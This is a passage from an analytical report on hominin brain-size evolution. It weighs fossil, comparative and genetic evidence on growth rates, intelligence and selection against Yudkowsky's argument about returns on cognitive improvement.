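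Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) made the most elaborate attempt to separate the two kinds of change, in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They used 285 skulls from the past seven million years and 431 estimates of body mass. Because nobody knows the exact hominin family tree, they ran each model on 1,000 possible trees. They paired each tree with a different version of the data, using plausible values for uncertain ages, body masses and species labels.

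Their models compare the averages of different species, and also early and late members of the same species. Across species, body mass predicted brain size well, and adding the date did not detectably improve the prediction. Within species, later members had larger brains, and body mass made no detectable difference. Püschel and colleagues conclude that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and that new species kept these gains as their bodies became larger. This directly contradicts Tattersall and colleagues. The result held under several changes to the species labels, including one that merged all the early forms of *Homo erectus* into a single species.

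The weak point is body mass, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate of their own. Skulls are seldom found with enough of the skeleton to provide one. Püschel and colleagues gave each of these skulls a random value from the range for its species, matched by period and region where they had enough fossils. Random values would hide most of any link between brain and body size within a species, so some of the growth they attribute to the brain alone may reflect larger bodies. They point out that this link is also weak within living primate species, and a different way of filling the gaps gave the same result. The finding that brains grew within species is fairly secure, because Du and colleagues reached it without using body mass. It is less certain how much brains grew relative to bodies.

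### Whether growth sped up

Yudkowsky's 2008 post called the pace of improvement linear or accelerating, but for brain size the choice between these words depends partly on the units. Gingerich's straight line through the 233 skulls has the equation

**ln(volume) = 7.253 − 0.416 × age**

where ln is the natural logarithm, volume is in cubic centimetres and age is in millions of years. Putting in four ages gives:

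| Age (million years) | Volume (cm³) | Gain over the previous million years (cm³) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 405 | – | – |
| 2 | 615 | 209 | 52 |
| 1 | 932 | 317 | 52 |
| 0 | 1,412 | 481 | 52 |

Brain growth accelerated in cubic centimetres, with the last million years adding more than twice as much as the first, but the percentage rate was constant, with brains doubling about every 1.7 million years. Any straight line on a logarithmic scale has a constant percentage rate, so the constant rate here is not a finding about hominins. The example only shows that the same curve can be described as accelerating or constant.

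Most researchers in this field prefer percentages. Gingerich argues that similar brains should be compared by their proportion, and Du and colleagues consider a rise from 400 to 800 cm³ more biologically meaningful than one from 1,000 to 1,400. Percentages are sensible for comparing bodies, but Yudkowsky's argument is about cognition, so the right scale depends on how much cognitive ability each increase in brain size adds. Three patterns of ability are compatible with this same curve. If every cubic centimetre adds the same amount of ability, ability accelerated. If every 52% increase adds the same amount, ability rose at a constant pace. If each further 52% increase adds less than the one before, ability rose more and more slowly.

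The actual skulls depart from the straight line. Gingerich describes two phases of growth with a plateau between them. As a rough check, suppose brain size was 450 cm³ before the first phase, 900 cm³ on the plateau and 1,450 cm³ at the end of the second phase. The first phase then added 90 cm³ per 100,000 years and the second 79 cm³, nearly the same pace. In percentages, the first added 15% per 100,000 years and the second only 7%. The plateau figure is approximate. At 850 cm³, the second phase is slightly faster in cubic centimetres but still slower in percentages.

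A larger dataset gives a similar result. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, used 985 skulls of hominins and fossil apes from the past ten million years. They fitted a line whose slope could change where that improved the fit. Converted from their logarithmic units, brain size grew by about 7% per million years until 2.1 million years ago, then by about 124% per million years, and from 1.5 million years ago by about 55%. Proportional growth therefore fell by more than half 1.5 million years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, refitted the same data and also found a slowdown, but dated it to 1.3 million years ago, and the later rate is very uncertain. Part of the slowdown comes from averaging Gingerich's second plateau with his second growth phase.

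This counts somewhat against the claim that growth never slowed, but the slowdown is mild and appears only in percentage terms. On the line that DeSilva and colleagues fitted, brains were gaining at least as many cubic centimetres per century at the end of the Ice Age as at the height of the first burst, because a smaller percentage of a much larger brain can be just as much tissue.

Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew slowly within early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster within later ones such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*. The correlation between a species' date and its rate of growth was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. The researchers worked with logarithms, so the acceleration is in percentage growth and isn't an artifact of the choice of units. They conclude that no single constant pressure drove brain growth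 across all hominins. However, few species have enough skulls for a reliable trend of their own, and even *Australopithecus afarensis* has too few for a separate estimate.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things. DeSilva and colleagues pooled all species and used absolute brain volume, so the arrival of larger-bodied, larger-brained *Homo* about 2 million years ago shows up as a burst of growth. In the models of Püschel and colleagues, differences in body mass between species account for much of that jump. The remaining growth happened within species and was fastest late in the record.

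Researchers disagree about whether to correct for body size. Without the correction, a hominin that only became bigger may seem to have gained brainpower. But correcting turns every error in estimating body mass into an error in relative brain size, which is why Du and colleagues left it out. The early burst still appears in at least one analysis that makes the correction. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* compares hominin brains with those expected for primates of the same body mass. The australopiths, the group that includes *Australopithecus*, have brains about as large as expected for apes of their size, and relative brain size begins to rise steeply when *Homo* appears, dated here to about 2.5 million years ago.

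Measuring the skulls introduces further error. Tattersall and colleagues mention a skull from Ngawi in Java whose volume is 870 cm³ when measured by the water a cast of its interior displaces, and 959 cm³ when reconstructed from a scan. That 10% gap is as large as the standard deviation of brain volume among living people. Such errors partly cancel across hundreds of skulls, but they can create or remove a trend in a species with three or four skulls.

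These uncertainties are too large to tell from the fossils whether the proportional pace halved, held steady or doubled. But brains grew too much in the past 700,000 years for the pace to have slowed tenfold at each step.

### Two late species with small brains

Not every hominin lineage evolved a larger brain. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago, when early members of our species were already living elsewhere in Africa. Its two best-measured skulls have volumes of 465 and 560 cm³. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 100,000 years ago or later, and its one measured skull has a volume of 426 cm³. That is slightly less than the average for *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived three million years earlier.

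Both species had small bodies, but Tattersall and colleagues think body size alone doesn't explain their small brains. They think these lineages most likely kept their ancestors' low ratio of brain to body size, and they doubt that either species belongs in the genus *Homo*. If they are right, two hominin lineages went for a very long time without a lasting increase in brain size.

Researchers usually remove these species before they calculate a trend. Gingerich plots them but leaves them out of every calculation because he considers them clearly distinct from the lineage that led to us. DeSilva and colleagues ran their analysis with and without them. Adding four small skulls to the other 981 merged the two early bends in the trend line into one, somewhere between 2.2 and 1.7 million years ago, and slightly worsened the fit. Püschel and colleagues tested whether the two species followed a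 different pattern from the rest and found that their main results did not change.

Leaving these lineages out is reasonable when describing our own ancestors, but Gingerich's 52% per million years is then the pace of a lineage chosen because it ended with large brains. A hominin picked at random from two million years ago might have had descendants with brains no larger than its own. As with chimpanzees, we can't tell from skulls alone whether these lineages were under the same selection for intelligence as ours.

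### Whether brains have shrunk since the Ice Age

The most recent part of the series is the most contested. DeSilva and colleagues found a third change in the trend about 3,000 years ago, after which brain size fell. They estimated that it fell fifty times as fast as it had earlier grown, which amounts to a loss of about 11% over 3,000 years.

Villmoare and Grabowski objected that the data could not support such a precise date. Of the 987 skulls they counted in the dataset, 578 were from the most recent hundred years, and only 23 were from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the decline supposedly began. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. DeSilva and colleagues had linked the decline to the rise of complex societies, which took over the storage of knowledge from individual brains. But such societies arose at different times in different regions, so looking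 for a single date in a global sample is a poor test of the idea.

Villmoare and Grabowski then replaced the individual *Homo sapiens* skulls with averages for each century, so that the hundreds of recent skulls would not dominate. They found no bend and no significant trend over either the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000. They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" throughout.

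DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that the century averages give a century with one unusual skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. They also revised their data, replacing a disputed collection and adding skulls from the thinly covered period. In the revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the Ice Age average 1,458 cm³, and recent ones average about 1,304 cm³. They found no trend within the Ice Age, so the loss must have come afterwards.

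The estimated decline in brain size depends on the average used for living people. Villmoare and Grabowski cited published estimates of about 1,340 to 1,460 cm³, and the top of that range would mean no decline. DeSilva and colleagues recalculated the range from the same publications as 1,308 to 1,392 cm³. The broadest of these collections, with 5,288 skulls from 122 populations, averages 1,349 cm³, which is still 109 cm³, or 7%, below the average for earlier humans. Previous studies of other samples also found a decline, including one of more than 14,000 skulls that put the loss at 100 to 150 cm³.

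Living people probably have brains about 7 to 11% smaller than those of their Ice Age ancestors. It is much less certain that the decline began 3,000 years ago. DeSilva and colleagues showed that skulls from after that date are smaller on average than skulls from before it, but that would also be true if the decline had begun 10,000 years ago.

Smaller bodies account for only part of the loss. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that the roughly 5 kg drop in body mass since the Ice Age would reduce the brain by 22 cm³. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols, probably made possible by language, needed less brain tissue than the older way of thinking. But they place that change around 100,000 years ago, some 90,000 years before skulls shrank. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, a mathematical model of brain growth also puts the decrease too early, about 180,000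 years ago, and yields a loss of only about 20 grams.

If the loss was genetic rather than a result of poorer diets, it is direct evidence that brain size can evolve much faster than the long-run trend. The loss was about a tenth in 10,000 years, compared with long-run growth of 4% per 100,000 years.

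## Whether a larger brain means more intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument is about how much more capable hominins became, but skulls preserve only the volume and outer shape of a brain. To judge how much an extra 100 cm³ of brain affected capability, researchers study living species, in which they can measure both brains and behaviour.

### Absolute and relative brain size

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and a sperm whale's about six times. Larger bodies need more brain to run them, so many researchers prefer to measure relative brain size, usually with the encephalization quotient (EQ). EQ is an animal's brain size divided by the typical brain size for its body mass. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* puts the human EQ at seven relative to other mammals and three relative to other primates.

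The formula for primates in Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, is:

**EQ = brain volume in cm³ / (0.127 × body mass in grams^0.729)**

It gives 3.3 for a person of 65 kg. The table shows the results for three other primates, using round body masses of 3, 45 and 120 kg. The volumes come from the same dataset and differ slightly from the averages given earlier for chimpanzees and hominins.

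| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | EQ | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufted capuchin | 67 | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Western gorilla | 490 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

The biologist Simon Reader and colleagues searched more than 4,000 publications for reports of primates using tools, extracting hidden food, innovating, learning from one another and deceiving one another. The behaviour score averages the counts for these five behaviours after correcting for how much researchers have published on each species. One point is roughly one standard deviation.

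The gorilla has the largest brain of the three, the capuchin has the highest EQ, and the chimpanzee has the highest score. Diet may explain part of the gorilla's low score, since an animal that eats mostly leaves and stems has little use for tools. Great apes as a group outperform other primates in laboratory tests, the opposite of what the gorilla's low EQ would suggest.

Across many species, absolute brain size predicts intelligence better than encephalization quotient (EQ) does. Robert Deaner and colleagues found this in 2007 when they pooled laboratory tests of nonhuman primates, a result that *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls counterintuitive. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found the same using scores for behaviour in the wild. Across 68 species, after accounting for shared ancestry, a brain one standard deviation larger went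 with a score 0.55 standard deviations higher. The figure for EQ was 0.26, just short of statistical significance.

Relative size may still be useful. Body mass alone also predicted the behaviour score, at 0.38, so body size may explain some of the success of absolute brain size. *Whatever you want* reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates. Relative size is the small part that remains, and *Why big brains?* points out that researchers disagree on how to calculate it. For hominins, absolute volume is probably the better guide, though still a rough one.

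### Counting neurons

Volume matters mainly because a larger brain can hold more neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that came from neurons, and counting a sample. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. An elephant has about 257 billion, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex has fewer than 6 billion. Estimates for the cortex of great apes range from about 6 to 9 billion.

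Humans have more cortical neurons than either elephants or apes, although elephants have larger brains and more neurons in total. But one count gave the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as a human. Either that count is too high, or a whale's cortical neurons contribute less to intelligence, or pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has been able to show.

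The counts also show that volume is a fair substitute for neuron number in primates but not in rodents. Larger rodent brains have larger, sparser neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kg. In primates, neuron density stays nearly the same, so doubling the brain roughly doubles the number of neurons. At the human density of about 65 million neurons per cubic centimetre, *Australopithecus afarensis* would have had about 29 billion neurons and the later Asian *Homo erectus* about 62 billion. Nobody can check these figures in fossils, but these hominins are closely enough related to humans for the estimates to be reasonable.

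Birds pack neurons much more tightly than mammals do. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, yet its pallium, the region corresponding to our cortex, has roughly as many neurons as the cortex of a capuchin monkey.

### Tests on distantly related species

The largest experiment comparing species on the same tasks, published by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, tested 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes its two tests. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move the food elsewhere. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall.

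Absolute brain volume best predicted success, but this may be true only of monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* notes that brain size was significantly linked to performance in monkeys and apes, with no such link in the other mammals. In the test with the moved food, only monkeys and apes did better than chance.

MacLean and colleagues tested few birds, and later bird experiments further weakened the case for brain volume as a predictor of performance. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three members of the crow family did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, though their brains are a small fraction of the size. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a songbird with an even smaller brain also performed strongly.

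Neuron counts seemed to explain crows' scores on the cylinder task better than brain volume did, but they don't fit the scores of parrots. Parrots have many pallial neurons and are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet four species did markedly worse than crows on the task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* leaves open whether parrots lack this kind of control or the task is a poor measure of it. Holding back a reaching movement is also a much simpler skill than planning or reasoning. Great apes score close to the maximum, so the task can't show how far humans are ahead of them.

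### Estimating the abilities of extinct species

If brain volume predicts behaviour in living primates, we could use the same relationship to estimate the behaviour of extinct ones from their skulls. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues did this for 68 extinct primates. They fitted three versions of the line relating volume to the behaviour score, used them to estimate a score for each fossil species, and averaged the results. They estimated the score for living humans in the same way.

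| Species | Volume used (cm³) | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 1.27 |
| *Homo habilis* | 624 | 2.02 |
| *Homo erectus* | 991 | 3.57 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,242 | 4.63 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1,349 | 5.08 |
| Neanderthal | 1,404 | 5.31 |

Yudkowsky's argument needs a measure of cognitive gain, but these estimates can't be used to test whether returns on brain size diminished. The method assumes that every extra cubic centimetre adds the same amount, so the estimates all lie on a straight line, rising 0.42 points for each extra 100 cm³. Their largest increase came after the human and gorilla lineages split about 10 million years ago, but this mostly follows from the growth in brain volume.

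The line's errors are also large compared with the steps it is used to estimate. It predicts a score of about 1.46 for an animal with a gorilla's brain size, but the gorilla's actual score is 0.02. That error is almost as large as the estimated step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzees outscore bonobos by 1.1 points with brains only 27 cm³ larger. For hominins, the method also extends the line far beyond the data, since no living primate except humans has a brain much larger than a gorilla's.

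A larger brain may partly serve social life rather than general intelligence. Robin Dunbar's *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* compares pairs of living primate species. The species with the larger brain for its body tended to live in larger groups, with a correlation of 0.61. Dunbar argues that risky, open habitats favoured larger groups as protection against predators, that holding these groups together took more brainpower, and that larger bodies then helped to support the larger brains.

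A statistical test favoured this order of causes over the alternatives, but it used correlations among living species, which rarely establish causation. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* makes the same point about virtually all the research in this area. If Dunbar is right, the growth of hominin brains measures something narrower than the problem-solving ability that matters for designing machines, although the capacity to keep track of dozens of relationships may have other uses.

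### Brain volume and test scores in living people

Comparing people with one another avoids the need for a test that is fair to different species, such as crows and gorillas. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined brain scans and IQ scores from more than 26,000 people in 194 samples. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, so differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores.

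Researchers had disagreed about this correlation for years, so Pietschnig and colleagues recalculated it in hundreds of defensible ways, varying which samples they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were 0.26 or lower. Early studies had reported much stronger correlations, including 0.51 in a group of 20 men. The estimates fell as samples grew, and selective publication had probably inflated them somewhat. Yudkowsky's figure of about 0.3 is therefore a little high.

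A single study of 13,600 people found an even weaker link. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), brain volume accounted for 2.1% of the variation in scores on a reasoning test, a correlation of about 0.14. Men had larger brains than women on average but scored no better.

The correlation of 0.24 between people's brain volume and IQ is a poor guide to evolution. A standard deviation is about 133 cm³ for brain volume and 15 points for IQ, so if the correlation were a law of nature, each extra 133 cm³ would add 3.6 points. A chimpanzee's brain is about 925 cm³ smaller than ours, so a chimpanzee would score 25 points below the average person, at 75. People who score 75 hold conversations and tell stories, which no chimpanzee has learned to do. So either volume matters far more between species than within ours, or most of the gap comes from something else.

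The correlation may not reflect an effect of volume. Yudkowsky notes that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could produce both a larger brain and a higher score. People with abnormally enlarged brains usually score lower, according to Medical Xpress' *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* (2015), so extra tissue doesn't help if it develops badly. A single correlation also can't show whether the benefit of extra volume shrinks as brains get larger.

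### More neurons or better wiring

Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size and no special increase in the cortex's share of them. On this view, humans are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they have more cortical neurons, and the high human EQ is misleading because great apes have unusually small brains for their large bodies.

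Yudkowsky holds instead that most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning it lies in how the neurons process information. One of his reasons is that evolution should have needed far less time just to enlarge the brain. But brains may have grown slowly because larger ones took a lot of resources to grow and run, or because their benefits did not yet outweigh their burdens. The time it took is therefore only weak evidence that the delay came from evolving better algorithms.

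The comparison between chimpanzees and people with an IQ of 75 is some evidence for his view, and *Homo floresiensis* may be more. Its brain was about 426 cm³, the size of an australopith's, and the volume method gives it a score of 1.19, just below a chimpanzee's. Yet archaeologists have found its bones in a cave along with stone tools, and no wild chimpanzee is known to make sharp-edged tools deliberately. If *Homo floresiensis* made the tools, its brain could do considerably more than the volume method suggests.

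Changes in brain shape are further evidence of reorganisation. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the earliest *Homo sapiens* had brains as large as ours but longer and less rounded, and that the modern shape developed gradually and was in place by 35,000 years ago. Measuring volume alone would not reveal this change, and nobody knows how much it affected thinking.

The two explanations, a larger brain and a better algorithm, overlap because a brain's wiring changes as it gets larger. The number of distinct cortical areas increases and the proportions between the brain's parts change, even if the genes that guide its growth hardly change. Part of what looks like a better algorithm may therefore come with extra size. In machines, engineers can often separate the effect of more computing power from that of a better program by changing one and holding the other fixed, but nobody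 can do this with a hominin.

However the dispute is settled, Yudkowsky concludes that the evolution of *Australopithecus* into *Homo sapiens* did not require a hundredfold larger brain, even after millions of years of improvements in wiring. He takes this as evidence against the idea that equal steps in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

The record rules out a very steep version of that idea but not a mild one, because exponential growth means multiplying by a constant factor, which can be small. On Gingerich's line, hominin brains grew exponentially, by 52% every million years. If cognitive ability rose by equal steps over the same periods, each step came with a 52% increase in brain size. With better wiring contributing as well, the extra volume alone accounted for less than a full step. The size of the factor matters a great deal in practice, since an AI could more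 easily obtain 52% more computing power for each step than ten times as much.

If wiring was the main source of improvement, fossil skulls are a poor record of when minds improved. Cognitive ability could have risen while brain size plateaued between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago, or kept rising while brains shrank after the Ice Age. It could also have stalled while brains grew. Skulls then provide no direct support for line 2 of the argument, that cognitive ability did not improve more slowly over time.

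### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky argues that if intelligence had become steeply harder to evolve, other species should have closed in on hominins, and they did not. This argument doesn't depend on a measure of brain size, but it does assume that those species were under comparable selection for intelligence. Without that assumption, hominins could have kept their lead even under sharply diminishing returns. Suppose ability rises by one step each time accumulated selection doubles. If hominins always had twice as much accumulated selection for intelligence as chimpanzees, they would stay exactly one step ahead. With a thousand times as much, Yudkowsky's own illustrative figure, they would be about ten steps ahead. Under constant returns, the gap would instead keep widening for as long as the selection pressures differed.

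*Homo sapiens* was also one of several intelligent species for most of its history. A hundred thousand years ago, Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and Denisovans lived further east. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours. Researchers long knew the Denisovans mainly from DNA, but in 2025 they identified a large-brained skull from Harbin in China as Denisovan. Both groups interbred with our ancestors and had disappeared by a few tens of thousands of years ago.

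These cousins are only a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because they inherited most of their lead over chimpanzees from an ancestor they shared with us. They therefore provide little evidence about how hard it is to evolve that lead from scratch. But they do show that we are alone today partly because other species went extinct, so we can't infer how hard the last few steps were from the number of species that survived.

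Large brains may make extinction more likely. Animals with larger brains tend to mature later and have fewer young, so their populations recover slowly from a disaster. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that primate species with higher scores did not last as long. This result calls for some caution because palaeontologists divide the well-studied hominin record into many species, which shortens the apparent life of each. If the pattern is real, some promising rivals could have died out before their intelligence developed very far.

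The first species to reach a certain level of intelligence may also prevent others from following. Ecologists have long argued that two species that depend on the same limited resources in the same way can't coexist indefinitely. One snake's venom doesn't stop a frog from evolving its own poison. But *Homo sapiens* spread from Africa across most of the world within about 50,000 years, taking land and prey wherever it went, so a species that needed another million years to catch up would not have had time.

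Exclusion can't explain the whole gap, though. Monkeys lived in South America without hominin rivals for more than 30 million years before humans arrived, yet the cleverest of them are capuchins, which crack nuts with stones. Greater intelligence may have been too hard for them to evolve, or they may never have been under much selection for it, and the lack of rivals is consistent with both explanations.

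Crows and parrots come closest to the independent competitors that Yudkowsky's argument requires. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived over 300 million years ago, yet they match great apes in some tests of self-control. Steep difficulty could explain why apes, crows and parrots separately evolved broadly similar abilities and none went much further. But a flying bird can't carry a much heavier head, so weight may have stopped crows and parrots at a level where better wiring would still have been an advantage.

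Humans are far outside this cluster. Increasing returns could explain this, but so could much stronger selection, or a threshold such as language beyond which the same brain became far more useful. The absence of rivals supports Yudkowsky's view only to the extent that hominins were not under unusual selection pressure for intelligence, and he thinks they almost certainly were.

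## Whether selection for intelligence was constant

Yudkowsky's simple argument assumes that selection on hominin brains was constant, while his careful version assumes that it rose. Nobody can observe which hominins had the most surviving children, so researchers have to infer past selection. They have worked backwards from the speed of brain growth, built models of what larger brains were good for, and looked for traces of selection in DNA.

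### How much selection the fossils require

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

**response = heritability × selection differential**

The selection differential is the gap between a trait's average among the animals that become parents and its average across their whole generation. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within one population that comes from inherited genetic differences and can respond to selection. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that grow 1 kg more wool than the flock average, and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will grow about 0.3 kg more than that average.

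We can solve this equation for the selection differential in hominins. On Gingerich's long-term trend, brains grew by about 0.0001 standard deviations per 25-year generation. Fossils don't reveal heritability, so we assume it was 0.5. The selection differential is then 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002 standard deviations. In living people, that would be less than 0.03 cm³ of brain.

This takes very little selection. If brain sizes follow a bell curve, the average rises by 0.0002 standard deviations when the 1 person in 20,000 with the smallest brain dies before having children. In a population of 10,000, that is one death every 50 years. Real selection is less precise. If the people who die have brains that average one standard deviation below the mean, 1 person in 5,000 has to die. Heritability also makes little difference, since lowering it to 0.1 only raises the deaths needed in the smallest-brain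 case from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 3,700.

A slow average can hide much faster changes that cancel out. Gingerich also estimated that average brain size changed by 0.15 standard deviations in a single generation, more than a thousand times the long-term rate. He extrapolated this from the differences between skulls of various ages. The estimated rate is close to the median of 814 rates from field studies of wild populations, but it would require about one person in six, those with the smallest brains, to die childless in each generation. At that speed, brains would have completed 3.2 million years of growth in about 90 generations. If the estimate is right, average brain size must have gone up and down constantly, with selection often favouring smaller brains.

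The estimate is probably much too high, because Gingerich's series has only two or three skulls for a typical age. Much of the difference between skulls of two ages is therefore variation between individuals. When Gingerich averaged the skulls within bins of 100,000 years, the one-generation rate fell to 0.009, and smoothing reduced it to 0.003. Even 0.003 is about 30 times the long-term rate, so selection could have been much stronger at some times than at others.

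The equation also gives only the net effect of selection. Suppose that people whose brains are one standard deviation above average have 2% more surviving children because they are cleverer, but 1.98% fewer because the extra tissue needs more food. The net advantage is 0.02%, which is what the long-term rate implies. If the benefit then doubles to 4% and the reduction rises to 3.98%, selection for cleverness has doubled, but average brain size increases at the same rate as before.

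If heritability stayed the same, net selection on brain size was about twice as strong in Gingerich's first growth phase as in the second, and close to zero on the plateaus. The faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found within later species would instead suggest that selection grew stronger. Selection varies in both patterns, but neither can be used to measure returns. The breeder's equation has the same form as the identity at the start of this report, with heritability as the gain in brain size per unit of selection, so calculating selection meant assuming a value for that gain. Someone who thought heritability had halved would conclude from the same skulls that selection had doubled.

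### Whether brains grew unusually fast

Average brain size also changes by chance, because luck partly determines who leaves the most children. With 5,000 breeding adults and a heritability of 0.5, this random drift moves the average by about 0.01 standard deviations in a typical generation, a hundred times the long-term rate. But random steps mostly cancel, so over the 127,600 generations in Gingerich's series they would typically add up to about 3.6 standard deviations, compared with an actual increase of about 13.

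Roseman and Auerbach ran a similar test using their own estimates of genetic variation. They found that the growth was 3.4 standard deviations from the change expected from drift alone, so drift would match it about once in 2,000 tries. A second model, in which new mutations balance the variation lost to drift, allows faster random change. Under that model the gap was 2.1 standard deviations, and drift would match the growth about once in 50 tries.

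The one-in-50 figure is weaker evidence than it appears, since researchers study hominins because their brains grew so much. However, brains grew separately in Asia, Europe and Africa, which makes luck a poor explanation, so selection was very probably involved.

Roseman and Auerbach asked how strong that selection had to be. They measured strength as the percentage change in fitness that goes with a 1% change in the trait. This averages about 0.3 in studies of wild populations. Gingerich's one-generation rate would require 1.67, which is strong but within the range biologists have observed. For the long-term rate, they give 0.01, but converting the units in the same way as for the one-generation figure gives about 0.001, an even weaker requirement. Either figure fits their conclusion that brain growth was fast but not out of the ordinary.

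This makes Yudkowsky's imagined thousandfold increase in selection less far-fetched than it sounds. A thousand times the long-term selection differential would be 0.2 standard deviations, which is normal for wild populations. But brains did not grow a thousand times faster, as they would have if the whole increase had gone into net selection for brain size. Most of any such increase must have acted on something else, such as wiring, or been offset by growing selection against large brains because of the burdens they impose.

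The speed at which hominin brain size increased doesn't show why larger-brained hominins had more children. Roseman and Auerbach suspect that brain size itself was not what mattered, but they call this an intuition that nobody can test.

### Models of what made larger brains worthwhile

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model to find out which kinds of problem could have produced a human-sized brain. The model follows females from birth and divides the body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each part uses energy at rates taken mainly from published measurements. The brain learns and stores skills, and the skills bring in energy, which the body uses for growth, upkeep and producing children. Genes control how much energy goes to each part of the body at each age, and this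 growth plan evolves.

Females in the model get energy by overcoming four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing nature with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing in a pair against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of these challenges that best reproduced the adult brain and body weights of each *Homo* species. The best match for *Homo sapiens* was about 60% facing nature alone, 30% facing nature with a partner, 10% competing in pairs, and almost no competition between individuals.

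Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of spending energy on a large brain of their own. Competition between individuals sometimes made brains larger, but with bodies smaller than ours. Some contests between groups set off arms races in which brain size collapsed or never stabilized. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath 2018) explains why competition was so poor at producing large brains. A gain in skill brings in less extra energy when rivals become more skilled too, whereas nature does not become harder in response. Once rivals are clever enough, individuals do better by having children early than by putting energy into a brain.

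In every version of the model, each added skill is worth less than the one before, because there is an upper limit on how efficiently an individual can get energy. Human-sized brains still evolved, but only when the returns on skill diminished slowly, so that young people kept gaining a lot from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have slowed this decline by giving them more to learn.

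The close match to human brain and body weights is only modest evidence that the model is right, because the researchers could adjust three proportions and the shape of the returns to match two numbers. The model also gets the timing of childhood and adolescence roughly right, but the researchers tuned some of its other settings by hand to fit human growth curves. McElreath adds that the model leaves out cultural change and that some of its predictions are sensitive to how skill affects reproduction.

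The 2018 model calculated only the end point of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) also modeled the path to it. In the run for *Homo sapiens*, adult brains evolved from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg without any direct selection for brain size. The only trait under direct selection was the number of mature follicles in the ovaries, which determines fertility in the model. A mutation that puts more energy into a girl's brain can make her better at getting food as an adult, which leaves her more energy for reproduction. Mutations for larger brains therefore tended to increase fertility, and spread for that reason.

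The model's assumptions rule out direct selection on any trait except follicles, because everyone has the same chance of survival at every age and only follicles affect fertility. Larger brains still led to more offspring early in the run by improving skills, which most people would call selection for larger brains. The model shows that brains could have grown larger without direct selection on their size, but such selection may still have occurred. Roseman and Auerbach favour almost the opposite explanation, which comes from work by the anthropologist Mark Grabowski. In his account, selection on brains drove the growth and larger bodies were a by-product.

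Selection also had clearly diminishing returns in the 2024 model. Selection for more follicles continued throughout the run, but the population responded less and less, until brains stopped growing. By then, almost no genetic variation remained that could raise fertility further.

In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and the anthropologist Aida Gómez-Robles compared the model's paths with fossils. The model divides time into steps, each long enough for a mutation to spread. They treated each step as 11,500 years for illustration.

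| Species | Brain growth in the model | Brain growth in the fossils |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | gradual, over about 2.8 million years | broadly similar |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | complete after about 1.1 million years | full size reached only after about 2.2 million years |
| Neanderthals | complete after about 1.1 million years | continued until less than 100,000 years ago |
| *Homo erectus*, Asian | quick rise from 700 to 1,000 g, then level | slower rise |
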